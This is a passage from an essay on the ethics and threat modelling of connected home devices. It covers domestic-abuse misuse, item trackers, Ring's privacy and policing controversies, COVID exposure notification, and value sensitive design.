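The answer to "what can go wrong?" depends partly on the prompts that engineers use. A common set is STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced. Its six letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, argue that STRIDE covers only two of the five kinds of abuse in Slupska and Tanczer's threat model. They offer a second set of prompts, HARMS, about what users can do to one another:

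- **Harassment:** Can someone use the system to send hurtful messages or cause a disturbance?
- **Access and infiltration:** Can someone get in without permission, let others in, or gain more control than other users?
- **Restrictions:** Can one user limit or remove another's access?
- **Manipulation and tampering:** Can someone change settings or data to mislead or control another user?
- **Surveillance:** Can users observe one another, either directly or through logs?

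Turk and colleagues applied both HARMS and STRIDE to a smart speaker. With HARMS, they noticed that whoever sets up the speaker could register another adult as a child and apply parental controls, which was not in their STRIDE analysis. With STRIDE, they considered someone altering the speaker's hardware, for instance by disconnecting its mute button, which they had missed with HARMS. They recommend using the two together. HARMS would also have helped the team that added a delete button to its speaker's app, because its question about logs raises the problem of one account holder hearing everybody's recordings.

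The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary product team would find with the same prompts, because Turk and colleagues devised HARMS and did both analyses themselves.

For *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2024) bought 13 popular devices in early 2020, including cameras, doorbells, fitness trackers and a children's watch. They tested how easily each device could be misused, adapting a method that designers use to assess ease of use. Two of the researchers followed the makers' instructions, without hacking, and used each device taking the roles of survivor and abuser, and of main and secondary user.

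They found seven recurring weaknesses. The first three were that users often could not tell which people had access, which phones or computers were logged in, and which other devices were receiving data. A fitness tracker, for example, paired itself with a phone and displayed the owner's private text messages. Some devices gave no light or sound when their sensors were active. Others kept no accessible record of who had used them. On one smart home hub, every sign of live viewing disappeared when the viewer stopped. Websites connected to the devices sent no warning when someone logged in. Finally, anyone who could open the owner's email could take over many of the accounts by requesting a new password.

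Most of the proposed remedies make existing access visible, and Brown and colleagues think some would need only minor coding. They say makers overlook these weaknesses because designers often assume that improving security and privacy will also improve safety, meaning preventing harm to people. A camera with strong encryption and a strict privacy policy can still be unsafe for the person it films.

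Visibility helps most when the survivor can act on it. After a separation, the survivor can use a list of connected phones to find and remove a former partner's phone. If the couple still live together, the survivor may learn that the partner is watching but be unable to object. An indicator light still has some value then, because it shows when the camera is off, but it can't make the survivor less afraid of the partner, which is the larger problem.

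Critics and defenders of technical remedies agree more than their language suggests. Hutchings warns against relying on "technosolutionism" for complex social problems, and compares technical fixes alone to smoke detectors in a building without fire exits. But Hutchings also asks the industry to make secret monitoring difficult and plan for hostile administrators, which is engineering work. Slupska and Tanczer say technical measures can't solve the problem without social and legal support. Defenders can fairly answer that the forty papers had a poor threat model and that engineers can write better ones.

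Even a better threat model has limits. Hutchings observes that a parent checking that a child has reached school and a person spying on a partner may use the same tracking feature in the same way, so no engineer can block one without blocking the other. ETSI (2023), a European standards body, defined "coercive control-resistant design" in conference slides as reducing an attacker's ability to use a product for harm without limiting the "intended user". That goal is reasonable when a maker knows who the intended user is, but in an abusive household the two people may disagree about that.

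### Item trackers

Trackers for keys and luggage are a good test of whether makers can protect people from a device's owner, because makers have changed them for that purpose. Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in 2021, sends out a short Bluetooth signal containing an identifier. Nearby Apple devices pick up the signal and report their location in encrypted form, and only the tag's owner can read the reports. The identifier changes regularly so that strangers can't follow the tag. This design protects the owner's privacy very well, but it does nothing for someone whose partner has hidden a tag in their car, because the partner owns the tag and can read its reports.

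Unwanted-tracker alerts use the phone of the person being tracked as a detector. If the phone keeps picking up the same tag in different places while the tag is away from its owner, it warns its user, who can then make the tag play a sound. The tag should change its identifier often to protect its owner from being followed, but it should also keep the same identifier long enough for a phone to recognise it, to protect someone carrying it unknowingly. The specification that Apple and Google drafted in 2023 resolves this conflict by having a tag change its identifier every 15 minutes when it is near its owner and only once a day otherwise.

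Trackers trigger warnings only when they are away from their owners, since otherwise a passenger would get warnings about the driver's keys. But this rule makes the system weaker against a partner who lives with the survivor. An AirTag makes a noise when moved only after 8 to 24 hours away from its owner. If the survivor drives to work and comes home within eight hours, the tag is back near its owner before the alarm would sound.

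Alerts have become more useful as more phones support them. Hutchings recalls that people once had to guess which brand of tracker someone might be using, download the matching app, and often scan by hand in one place after another. In the interviews by Stephenson and colleagues, AirTags were the only devices that announced themselves, but a support worker noted that many clients did not have iPhones. In May 2024 Apple and Google released alerts that work on both iPhones and Android phones, which removed that obstacle for tags that follow the specification. Interviewees had also come across trackers that find their position by satellite and report it over the mobile network. These don't need passing phones, so Bluetooth alerts don't detect them.

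Interviews can't show how often the alerts catch a hidden tag, because people can't report tags they never found. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to run trials in which they hide tags and count the warnings. Some of the tags would need to return to their owner each night, or the trials would overstate how well the alerts work for people who live with an abuser.

The alerts meet Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule for technological fixes quite well for secret tracking, because a hidden tag depends on secrecy and an alert removes it. They do less against control, since some abusers openly demand to know where their partner is, and an alert then tells their partner nothing new. A survivor who finds a tag also has to decide whether to remove it. Freed and colleagues warn that uninstalling spyware can provoke worse violence by cutting off the abuser's access, and removing a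 tag could do the same.

Alerts also make trackers less useful against theft, because a thief with a phone gets the same warning as someone whom a partner is following. A maker therefore has to decide whether protecting people from stalkers matters more than recovering stolen bicycles. Most people would probably say that it does, but this is a moral decision that engineering can't settle.

### Nannies and other domestic workers

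A bystander is someone who is recorded or affected by a device they neither bought nor control. Nannies, cleaners and live-in carers are bystanders throughout their working day. Security researchers have often treated them worse than other bystanders in threat models, by casting them as suspects. Two analyses of the August lock included a household worker with temporary access among the possible attackers, along with a thief and an Airbnb guest.

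On the smart lock, the employer would normally be the Owner and the nanny a Guest. The employer can see when the nanny arrived, limit the hours when the lock will open for her, and remove her access, while she can't see the record of her own movements. Parents have good reasons for some of this, since they are leaving a child with someone and want to know who has been in the house. But an employer could also use the record to deduct pay for a late arrival, and the nanny couldn't check it. Letting Guests see their own entries in the record would correct that imbalance without making the parents less secure.

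Other measures depend on the employer's goodwill. A maker can fit a light that shows when a camera is recording, but the employer can still refuse to switch the camera off. A nanny who objects may lose her job. A live-in worker may also lose her home, and a migrant whose visa depends on the employer may risk losing the right to stay in the country. Giving both people equal accounts would not remove this imbalance of power, just as it would not in an abusive relationship.

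Asking workers what worries them can change the list of threats. In a study published in 2022, Slupska and colleagues held workshops where 32 migrant domestic workers in Britain identified threats to their privacy and security. The workers put government surveillance first, followed by scams and harassment, and then monitoring by employers. A camera maker who had learned to think about hostile account holders would have planned for monitoring by employers, but no setting on the camera could have dealt with government surveillance.

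## Can a device that protects its data still be wrong to build or use?

A nanny who keeps quiet about a camera because objecting would lose her the job has not agreed to it. Makers of connected devices still rely heavily on agreement. Their set-up screens ask the buyer to accept some terms, and the company then treats whatever the terms describe as permitted. Allhoff and Henschke (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, show how weak that permission can be. They begin with an American woman who sued the maker of a connected sex toy in 2016 after learning that the company was collecting users' preferred vibration settings, the dates and times of use, and the email addresses of registered owners. Her complaint was that the company had not asked permission to collect the data, so better encryption would not have resolved it.

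### Assent and informed consent

Assent is saying yes, while informed consent also requires knowing what one is agreeing to. Allhoff and Henschke take this standard from medicine. A patient needs to know that a drug may cause nausea, because that could change the decision, but doesn't need to understand how the drug acts on molecules. EU law sets a similar standard for personal data, defining consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and requiring a statement or a clear affirmative action.

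Device makers usually seek consent through a licence agreement, which Allhoff and Henschke consider both too detailed and not detailed enough. It runs to pages of legal and technical language, so people accept it just to dismiss it. Yet every user gets the same text, whether the device is in an office or a bedroom. Someone who read all of it might learn that the company can use recordings for "product improvement" but not that a contractor might watch them. Both faults probably arise because a company's lawyers want to cover every possible claim, which makes the text long, and to keep the company's options open, which makes it vague.

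Buyers also cannot discuss the terms with the seller the way a patient can question a doctor and discuss other treatments. Nobody at Apple will negotiate with a customer who dislikes a clause in the iTunes terms. American courts have disagreed about whether such terms are binding. One court refused to enforce conditions printed on a software box, which the buyer had supposedly accepted by opening it, while others have enforced such conditions.

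A better consent screen could fix some of this. The smart speaker's maker could ask a short, specific question, such as "Our staff may listen to some of your recordings to correct mistakes. Do you allow this?" The "yes" and "no" buttons could be the same size, and the speaker could work either way, so the owner would have a real choice. The maker would have to ask again whenever it found a new use for the recordings.

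A company can't disclose what it doesn't yet know, however good its disclosure screen is. Henschke has argued that many harmless-looking readings, once combined, can reveal as much about a person as a medical file, and nobody can list those inferences in advance. The screen also reaches only the person holding the phone. A video doorbell films whoever comes to the door and often the pavement behind them, and many of the people it records never see the screen.

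### The case against Ring

The imaginary smart speaker closely resembles the products of Ring, a doorbell and camera company that Amazon bought in 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Ring in May 2023. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017 every Ring employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could watch and download every customer's videos. Over three months in 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first said it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. In 2018 another employee gave information about a customer's recordings to her ex-husband.

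Outsiders also broke into the accounts of more than 55,000 American Ring customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Ring had allowed passwords as simple as "abcd1234" and done too little to block repeated guesses. Some attackers used the cameras' speakers to taunt children with racist slurs. Ring offered a second login step from May 2019, but fewer than 2 per cent of customers adopted it that year.

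The settlement announced by the FTC required Ring to pay $5.8 million, delete customer videos and face data obtained before 2018, and restrict who could watch recordings. Standard engineering could have prevented most of the harm in this case, so it is a good argument for taking privacy and security seriously.

The complaint also shows that a clear request for consent can reduce the material a company has to use. Until December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned only a right to use recordings for product improvement. Ring then described the practice in its privacy policy, in dense legal language, and asked customers to tick a box. From January 2018, it limited its research to publicly posted videos and those of employees, contractors, friends and family who had agreed in writing to a plain description. This left Ring with far less material, which may explain why it had not asked for clear consent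 before.

### What end-to-end encryption protects

With end-to-end encryption, a doorbell scrambles its video before sending it, and only the owner's devices hold the keys. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes how its cameras encrypt each frame with a key that changes every five minutes. The owner's phones, tablets and web browsers can work out the same keys, while Ring stores video that it can't read. The employee who searched for bedrooms couldn't have watched these videos. According to Consumer Reports, police can't get readable footage from Ring in this mode even with a legal order, although they can serve an order on the owner instead.

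Owners who turn on end-to-end encryption lose some features. A server can't search for a red van in pictures that it can't decrypt, so Ring's video search, written descriptions of events and cloud-based alerts stop working. Owners also can't share the camera with another person's account. Consumer Reports adds person detection and face recognition to the list and suggests that some owners might not find the encryption worth the loss. Ring has offered end-to-end encryption since 2021, but only as an option, and the history of its second login step suggests that few people choose optional protections.

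In August 2026 Ring announced a new default meant to keep the features. Ring receives a copy of each key, holds it in an isolated part of its servers that its staff can't log into, and uses it only for features the owner has switched on. It destroys the copy after 24 hours. After that, Ring can process a recording only if the owner's app sends the key again, for instance when the owner plays an old clip. Amazon compares this to lending a handyman a house key for as long as a job takes.

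The handyman comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly better than it is, because Ring's access is renewed every day. Ring's services decrypt video during the 24 hours, and the software that analyses the pictures doesn't yet run inside the isolated area, though Ring says it is exploring that. Older cameras can't encrypt video themselves, so their footage gets this protection only when it reaches Ring's servers. Still, a default that covers every customer may prevent more harm than a stronger option that hardly anyone uses.

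### People who pass the door

Both kinds of encryption control who can watch a recording, but neither requires the consent of the person recorded. The lack of consent became much more important with Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, which Amazon planned to release in the United States and Canada in December 2025. An owner who switches it on can label a visitor, and the app then reports "Emma at Front Door" instead of "person detected".

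To recognise Emma, the software has to measure the face of everyone who approaches and compare the result with the owner's list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out that this includes postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies, and argues that Amazon can't get consent from all of them. The problem lies in how the feature works, because the camera has to scan a face before it can check whether that person has agreed.

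Edward Markey, a US senator, asked Amazon how it would obtain informed consent from passers-by, delivery workers and guests. Amazon (2025) replied that customers agree to use its products lawfully, and that the app reminds them that the law may require consent. It referred him to the same answer when he asked how it would notify people approaching a house. It said that anyone who wants a recording deleted should contact the doorbell's owner. A delivery driver who passes a hundred such doors in a day would have to find out which have the feature switched on, persuade each owner to delete the recordings, and do it again after the next round.

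The letter describes some protections. The feature is off until an owner turns it on, and the software deletes unnamed faces after 30 days, though EFF had earlier reported that it kept them for up to six months. Amazon says it tests the software for accuracy across demographic groups, but it does not publish the results. These measures limit what happens to a faceprint, but strangers usually object to its existing at all. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature* reported a proposed class action by Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia man who says Ring cameras collected his face data when he visited friends and family. The six-month figure also appears in the suit.

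End-to-end encryption helps here because it disables face recognition, so an owner who chooses this strictest setting for their own sake also spares everyone who comes to the door from being scanned. But the choice belongs to the owner, who gains convenience from the scan and bears none of the burden.

### Police requests and neighbours

In January 2024 Ring stopped letting police ask for footage through its app. EFF (2024) welcomed this but remained sceptical of Ring's power to hand over video in emergencies without a warrant or the owner's permission. By EFF's account, Ring had used that power eleven times in the first part of 2022. Ring later resumed working with police through Community Requests, which lets police post appeals for footage of an incident and owners choose whether to respond. In its letter to Markey, Amazon reported 2,723 police departments on the service that connects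 agencies with Ring's neighbourhood app.

Ring's guidelines for police required a warrant before the company would hand over video, and promised in most cases to notify the account owner. They made no provision for notifying anyone else who was recorded. Community Requests are also voluntary only for the owner, who can send police a clip of a protest passing the house without the marchers' consent. Encryption can't prevent this, because the owner is entitled to decrypt the clip, and Ring's white paper says that its protections don't extend to videos customers share.

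In October 2025 Ring announced a plan to link Community Requests to Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates and alert police when a vehicle matches a "hot list" (Fortune, 2026). Police using Flock's software could have sent requests to Ring owners near an incident, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*. The companies cancelled the link in February 2026. Ring (2026) said the link would have taken much more time and money than expected, and that no customer's video ever went to Flock.

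The cancellation came days after an uproar over Ring's Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, in which a network of cameras finds a lost dog. As Fortune (2026) noted, the feature had nothing to do with Flock, and Ring did not mention the advertisement in explaining its decision. Search Party uses AI to look for a missing pet in the footage of participating cameras, and an owner whose camera finds a match decides whether to share the clip. Ring switched the feature on by default, so owners who never opened the settings took part without giving consent as the EU defines it.

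404 Media then obtained an email in which Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told staff that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and looked forward to a time when Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* reports Ring's reply that the feature "does not process human biometrics or track people". Ring also said that sharing had always been the owner's choice. A spokesperson told TechRadar that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the potential of features that customers control. As far as outsiders can tell, these answers describe the present feature accurately. But critics fear what the same cameras could do after an update, and Ring added face recognition within about two months of launching Search Party.

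Camera doorbells also change how neighbours see one another. A householder who would once have missed a stranger on the path now gets an alert and a video clip, which they can post for the whole neighbourhood to discuss. In 2019 the technology site Motherboard reviewed more than a hundred posts on Ring's Neighbors app from around its Brooklyn office, and found that most of the people users reported as suspicious were people of colour. The sample was small and came from one area, but no access control would prevent the harm it points to, because users were posting their own videos on an app designed for that purpose.

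Still, a doorbell may prevent or solve crimes. Ring's best example is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Providence police posted a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbours had sent 168 videos. Ring says one of the videos revealed a new witness who helped police identify the suspect's car. This serious benefit came from the least disputed part of the system, a public appeal that owners could ignore. The Flock link had not launched, and Ring does not credit face recognition with any part in the result.

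One successful appeal doesn't show how often the cameras help. In 2020 NBC News contacted 40 police forces that had worked with Ring for at least three months, and 13 said Ring footage had led to no arrests. A visible camera might also deter burglars, but measuring that would mean comparing streets that got doorbells with similar streets that did not, and checking whether the burglars had moved elsewhere. Without such a comparison, a town can't tell what benefit it gets in return for filming its pavements.

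### Exposure notification

Phone-based exposure notification for COVID-19 is a harder case for critics, because its privacy engineering was excellent and its purpose was good. Governments wanted phones to warn people who had spent time near someone infectious. The obvious design would have sent every phone's encounters to a central server, letting the state see who had met whom. In spring 2020, a group of mostly European researchers called DP-3T published a design that avoided this, and Apple and Google built a similar one into their phone operating systems.

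Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to produce identifiers, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth. The identifier changes every ten to twenty minutes, so a shop with a receiver can't follow a customer from one visit to the next. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive for two weeks. A phone uploads nothing unless its owner tests positive and agrees to share the daily keys for the days when they may have been infectious. Every other phone then downloads those keys, recreates the identifiers that the infected person's phone would have sent, and checks whether it has stored any of them. If it finds enough of them at close enough range, it warns its owner.

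An ordinary phone can do the matching. If 5,000 people report an infection in a day and each uploads 14 keys of 16 bytes, the download is about 1.1 megabytes. Each key yields 144 identifiers, so the phone checks about ten million of them. The server receives the keys of infected people but no record of whom they met. However, once an infected person's keys are public, anyone who had placed receivers around a city could link that person's identifiers and reconstruct their movements on the days the keys cover.

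Tamar Sharon argued in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2021) that this success hid another problem. Like Nissenbaum, she draws on Walzer's idea of separate spheres of justice. She accepts that Apple and Google earned their advantage in digital products fairly, but argues that they then used it to gain influence over health and politics, where they had earned none. She expects them to crowd out people with medical expertise, make governments depend on them for public services, and shape policy without answering to voters. Because the public debate was about privacy, and leading privacy experts applauded the design, the companies appeared to be defending citizens against their own governments.

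Events in Britain support her argument. The health service first built an app with a central server and tested it on the Isle of Wight. Because of Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth, the app detected only about 4 per cent of iPhones when it was not open on the screen, and in June 2020 the government abandoned it for Apple and Google's system. The companies also barred apps that used their system from collecting location data. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had visited. There were good privacy reasons for the rule, but it meant that two companies overruled an elected government on how to trace an epidemic.

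The designers can reply that the danger they guarded against was real. Singapore used a system in which the health ministry could decode an infected person's contacts, and promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. A server that never received the contacts can't reveal them, even if the government changes its policy. The designers can also say that Apple and Google already controlled the world's phones, so the system exposed their power more than it created it. Michael Veale, a member of the DP-3T team, nonetheless shared much of Sharon's worry. In a July 2020 *Guardian* article, he argued that the problem with the companies' toolkit was their control of the infrastructure, not privacy.

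The app also prevented a good deal of illness. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app for England and Wales in *Nature*, covering the period from its launch in late September 2020 to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. Roughly 6 per cent of those warned, or about 100,000 people, went on to test positive and might otherwise have spread the virus without knowing it. The researchers estimated that the app averted 284,000 infections when they modelled the effect of quarantine, and 594,000 when they compared neighbouring areas with different levels of use. The first figure depends on how strictly people stayed at home after a warning, and the second could be too high if careful people were also more likely to install the app. The lower end of the modelled range was still above 100,000.

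Sharon's argument applies even if the app worked, because the app could have saved thousands of lives and still left public health more dependent on two companies. A government therefore has to weigh the infections it can prevent now against the control it may need in the next epidemic, a choice that a privacy review of the app doesn't address.

### Privacy as a licence to collect

Doorbells and exposure notification suggest a more general objection, that privacy techniques can win acceptance for data collection that should not happen. People oppose a new camera or app for several reasons, and privacy is often the one with laws, experts and officials behind it. Once engineers have dealt with privacy, people with other objections have fewer allies and often nowhere to raise them. The Dutch ethics panel examined the Coronamelder without asking whether an app was the right solution. A town council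 that hears a doorbell network is encrypted may likewise feel that it has answered the residents who opposed the network, including those who didn't want a record of who visits whom.

EFF, a critic of Ring, pressed the company to add end-to-end encryption and wants it on by default. But critics reject the inference that if nobody unauthorised can see the data, nobody has a reason to object. It is unclear how often this inference changes a decision, because finding out would require comparing similar projects with and without privacy protections. Privacy experts' praise for Apple and Google suggests that it may, but doesn't show that governments would have refused a system with weaker privacy protections.

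Defenders have a strong answer: if one company refuses to build a careful version, somebody else often builds a careless one. Amazon's letter makes a mild form of this argument, calling face recognition a common feature in security cameras "and therefore one that customers expect". The argument depends on quantities that people seldom state. Suppose an unprotected product would do 100 units of harm and a protected one 40. If a maker refuses and a rival builds the unprotected product with probability *p*, the expected harm is 100*p*. On harm alone, building the protected product is better only if *p* is above 40 per cent. If reassured customers buy three times as many, the protected product does 120 units of harm, and building it is worse even if the rival is certain to go ahead. Nobody can measure these harms so neatly, but anyone who says "it would be built anyway" is guessing how likely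 a rival is to go ahead and how much the protections will increase sales.

It was reasonable to guess that governments would build exposure notification systems with or without DP-3T. Singapore had launched a centralised system before DP-3T published its design, and Britain and France later built centralised systems of their own. The DP-3T researchers were therefore choosing between designs, and staying out would have left governments with fewer alternatives to the worse, centralised one.

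The evidence on face recognition is more mixed. Flock declines to add it to its cameras, but Koebler (2026), in *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition to Flock*, reports that another company has offered police a way to "close the gap". That supports the defenders, since Flock's restraint did not stop another company from offering the technology. It also supports the critics, because the second company can add face recognition cheaply only where Flock's cameras are already installed, so the less harmful product made the more harmful one easier to introduce.

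Law can also make it less likely that a rival will build the same feature. Ring said it would not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which protect biometric data. Google paid $1.375 billion to settle a Texas case that included face data from its Nest cameras, and Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois and shut down its face recognition tools. In those places, a company that says somebody will build it anyway is probably wrong. Elsewhere it may be right, but Amazon is one of the largest sellers of doorbells and lobbies on privacy law, so it has some influence over whether somebody else does.

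## Can engineers build ethical values into a device?

Calling a camera doorbell wrong to build assumes that a design can be good or bad before anyone uses it. Many people who build technology doubt this. They argue that the same doorbell can help police find a gunman or help a householder harass a neighbour, and that only the user is responsible for the difference. If they are right, a device can't contain values, good or bad, so engineers can't build ethical ones into it.

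### Bridges, buildings and tomato harvesters

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case against this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people. His most famous example was about two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the public works chief Robert Moses had them built too low for twelve-foot buses. This kept poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, from reaching the public park at Jones Beach by the roads that white car owners used, and it would continue to do so long after Moses had lost power.

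The story is probably wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to a 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American authorities barred buses and other commercial vehicles from nearly all parkways, so Moses could hardly have let them in. Long Island also had a railway and many ordinary roads, and higher bridges would have cost much more. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", and Moses did veto a rail line to Jones Beach.

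Even if no one intended the bridges to exclude people, the example is still relevant to design. Low bridges could keep people from the beach only in combination with the ban on buses, the price of a car and the lack of a rail line. An engineer who wants an object to protect people will usually also depend on outside circumstances such as laws, prices and infrastructure.

Winner's other examples show that technology can harm people without anyone intending it. Disabled Americans in the 1970s pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements shut them out of public life, mostly because designers had never considered disabled people. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000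 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this, and Winner blamed decades of university research that favoured large agricultural companies.

Winner distinguished the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. He thought people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because money, equipment and habit soon make the early choices hard to undo. For a doorbell, the early choice is whether to point a networked camera at the street, and a later one is how many days to keep data on an unnamed face. Engineers usually get to make only the later choices.

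### The case for neutrality

Few philosophers defend neutrality at length, but Joseph Pitt did so in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) reduces Pitt's argument to two premises. If an object contained a moral value, people could find it by examining the object. But nobody who examines a gun or a bridge finds a value there, only materials in a certain shape. Pitt concludes that objects cannot contain moral values.

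Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Heyndels points out that this definition settles the question in advance, since a bridge can't endorse anything. In ordinary speech, a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, which an object might serve or frustrate.

Heyndels's main objection is that describing something as a lock requires saying what it is for, not just what it is made of. People can investigate what things are for, as biologists do with organs. Someone who establishes that a bench has spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on it has learned something about the values behind its design. Heyndels also counts harmful functions that nobody intended.

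On the neutral view, objects can never carry values, so even an imaginary counterexample would refute it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether Winner was right about Moses. But an imaginary bridge can't show how often designers succeed in building in a value. Connected devices are better evidence than bridges because people can inspect their default settings. Anyone with a Ring camera could check that its maker had switched on the search for lost dogs without asking.

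### When does a device embody a value?

If objects can carry values, engineers need a way to tell whether they have built one into a device. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) proposed that an object embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value, if using it properly promotes the value, and if it does so because they designed it that way.

A sea dike embodies safety, since engineers build dikes to prevent floods and dikes do prevent them. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, even though a murderer could use one, because nobody designed it for that. A pacemaker designed to help patients doesn't embody well-being if it is so badly made that it fails to help them.

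This definition separates the value that designers intend, the value that the object embodies, and the value that people realise by using it. Suppose a company wants to protect privacy and adds a sliding shutter to an indoor camera so that people can be sure nobody is watching them through it. If the shutter covers the lens but leaves the microphone on, the camera doesn't fully embody privacy, because someone can still listen. If the shutter also turns off the microphone but the owner never closes it, the camera embodies privacy but the household doesn't get any.

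Each failure needs a different remedy. To fix the microphone problem, the company has to redesign the camera. If the owner forgets to close the shutter, better instructions or a shutter that closes by itself might help. Sometimes the designers have to reconsider what they intended. For example, a shutter might make a nanny feel safe until she learns that her employer can open it remotely. In that case, the designers considered the owner's privacy but not hers.

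This account has more trouble with unintended harm. Nobody designed the Neighbors app to make householders suspicious of people of colour, so by this definition the app doesn't embody racial bias, even if posts expressing that suspicion are common. Defenders of the definition reply that once designers know about a systematic harm, they have a duty to redesign the product, and that until they do, it fails to embody fairness. This is a reasonable view of the designers' duties, but the difference between embodying a bad value and failing to embody a good one may not matter much to the people in the videos.

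Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that defining an object's values by intentions makes them hard to discover and doesn't allow them to change. Klenk instead looks at which actions an object makes more likely in its circumstances. A researcher could then compare how often people report strangers to the police before and after they install a doorbell, without knowing what anyone at the company had in mind. But almost any object can be misused, so without intentions as a test, critics might find a bad value in everything. Considering likelihood helps with this problem, because a bread knife in a kitchen makes slicing much more likely than stabbing.

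For connected devices, "proper use" matters at least as much as intention. An abusive partner who tracks the household through a smart lock is using it properly in this sense. The lock's designers may have embodied convenience in it and still given one partner control of the other's front door. Engineers can therefore use the account to check whether they have built in the values they chose, but they need another way to find out whose values to consider.

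### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed from the 1990s, is a method for building ethical values into technology. Designers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, they work out what the values at stake mean and who the technology affects, including "indirect stakeholders", who never use it themselves. In an empirical investigation, they study how those people think and behave. In a technical one, they examine which features support or obstruct each value, and build better features.

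Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning described one such project in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006). It concerned cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors. The team first broke informed consent down into testable conditions, such as whether people understand what they are told and have a clear chance to refuse. They then checked web browsers from 1995 to 1999 against these conditions and found that they had improved but still fell short. Finally, they changed the Mozilla browser to show cookies as they arrived, and tested the changes with users. Breaking consent into conditions gave the engineers something definite to build without reducing consent to a single button.

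Another of the group's studies, *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), bears directly on doorbells. Friedman, Kahn and colleagues put a camera on a building above a public plaza and showed its live picture on a large screen in an office inside. They surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed another 120, some watching the screen and others in the picture. Most people thought they should have some privacy even in a public place. More women than men had concerns about the camera, and the women were as concerned when watching as when being watched. A company that had interviewed only office workers, or mostly men, would have found fewer concerns.

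Critics ask whose values such a method serves. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in 2009 that designers who start from a ready-made list of values tend to find those values in the people they study, and proposed starting with fieldwork instead. Friedman's group had also assumed that some values are universal, though cultures express them differently. Borning and Michael Muller accepted much of this criticism in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They recommended that researchers soften the claim about universal values, explain where their lists come from, give participants more space to speak for themselves and be open about their own position.

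The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised a deeper objection in 2010, arguing that designers need an ethical theory to decide which values deserve support. A survey can show what people value, but they may value something they shouldn't, such as the power to check where a partner has been. Friedman and her colleagues have usually let designers choose their own theory. That makes the method easier to use among people who disagree about ethics, but it leaves the hardest conflicts to whoever runs the project.

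Designers have practical rules for some conflicts between values. One, "value dams and flows", tells them to avoid a feature that even a few people strongly oppose (a dam) and to favour features that many people like (a flow). Suppose a doorbell company asks 200 people about face recognition, and 120 like it while 12 strongly object. A majority vote would approve it. If strong opposition from 5 per cent of respondents blocks a feature, the 12 objectors are enough to stop it, but at a threshold of 10 per cent they are not. The rule protects minorities much better than an average score does, but somebody still has to choose the threshold and decide how many of the 200 should be people the doorbell would record at work, such as postal workers.

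Values also change after a product goes on sale. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues write that existing methods tend to assume designers can settle the relevant values once, although sustainability, for example, was not always a concern in energy technology. Software updates let the maker of a connected device respond to such changes by adding a protection years later, but the company can just as easily add face recognition to a camera that people bought without it.

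### Privacy by design

Privacy by design is a narrower programme that concentrates on one value. Ann Cavoukian set out its seven principles when she was privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. Under these principles, designers should prevent privacy problems before they happen, make privacy the default, embed it in the design, preserve the system's other functions, protect data throughout its life, be open about how the system works and keep users' interests central. Regulators still teach the principles, for instance in the *Guide to Privacy by Design* from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). Article 25 of the GDPR made the idea law in Europe by requiring "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that implement data protection principles.

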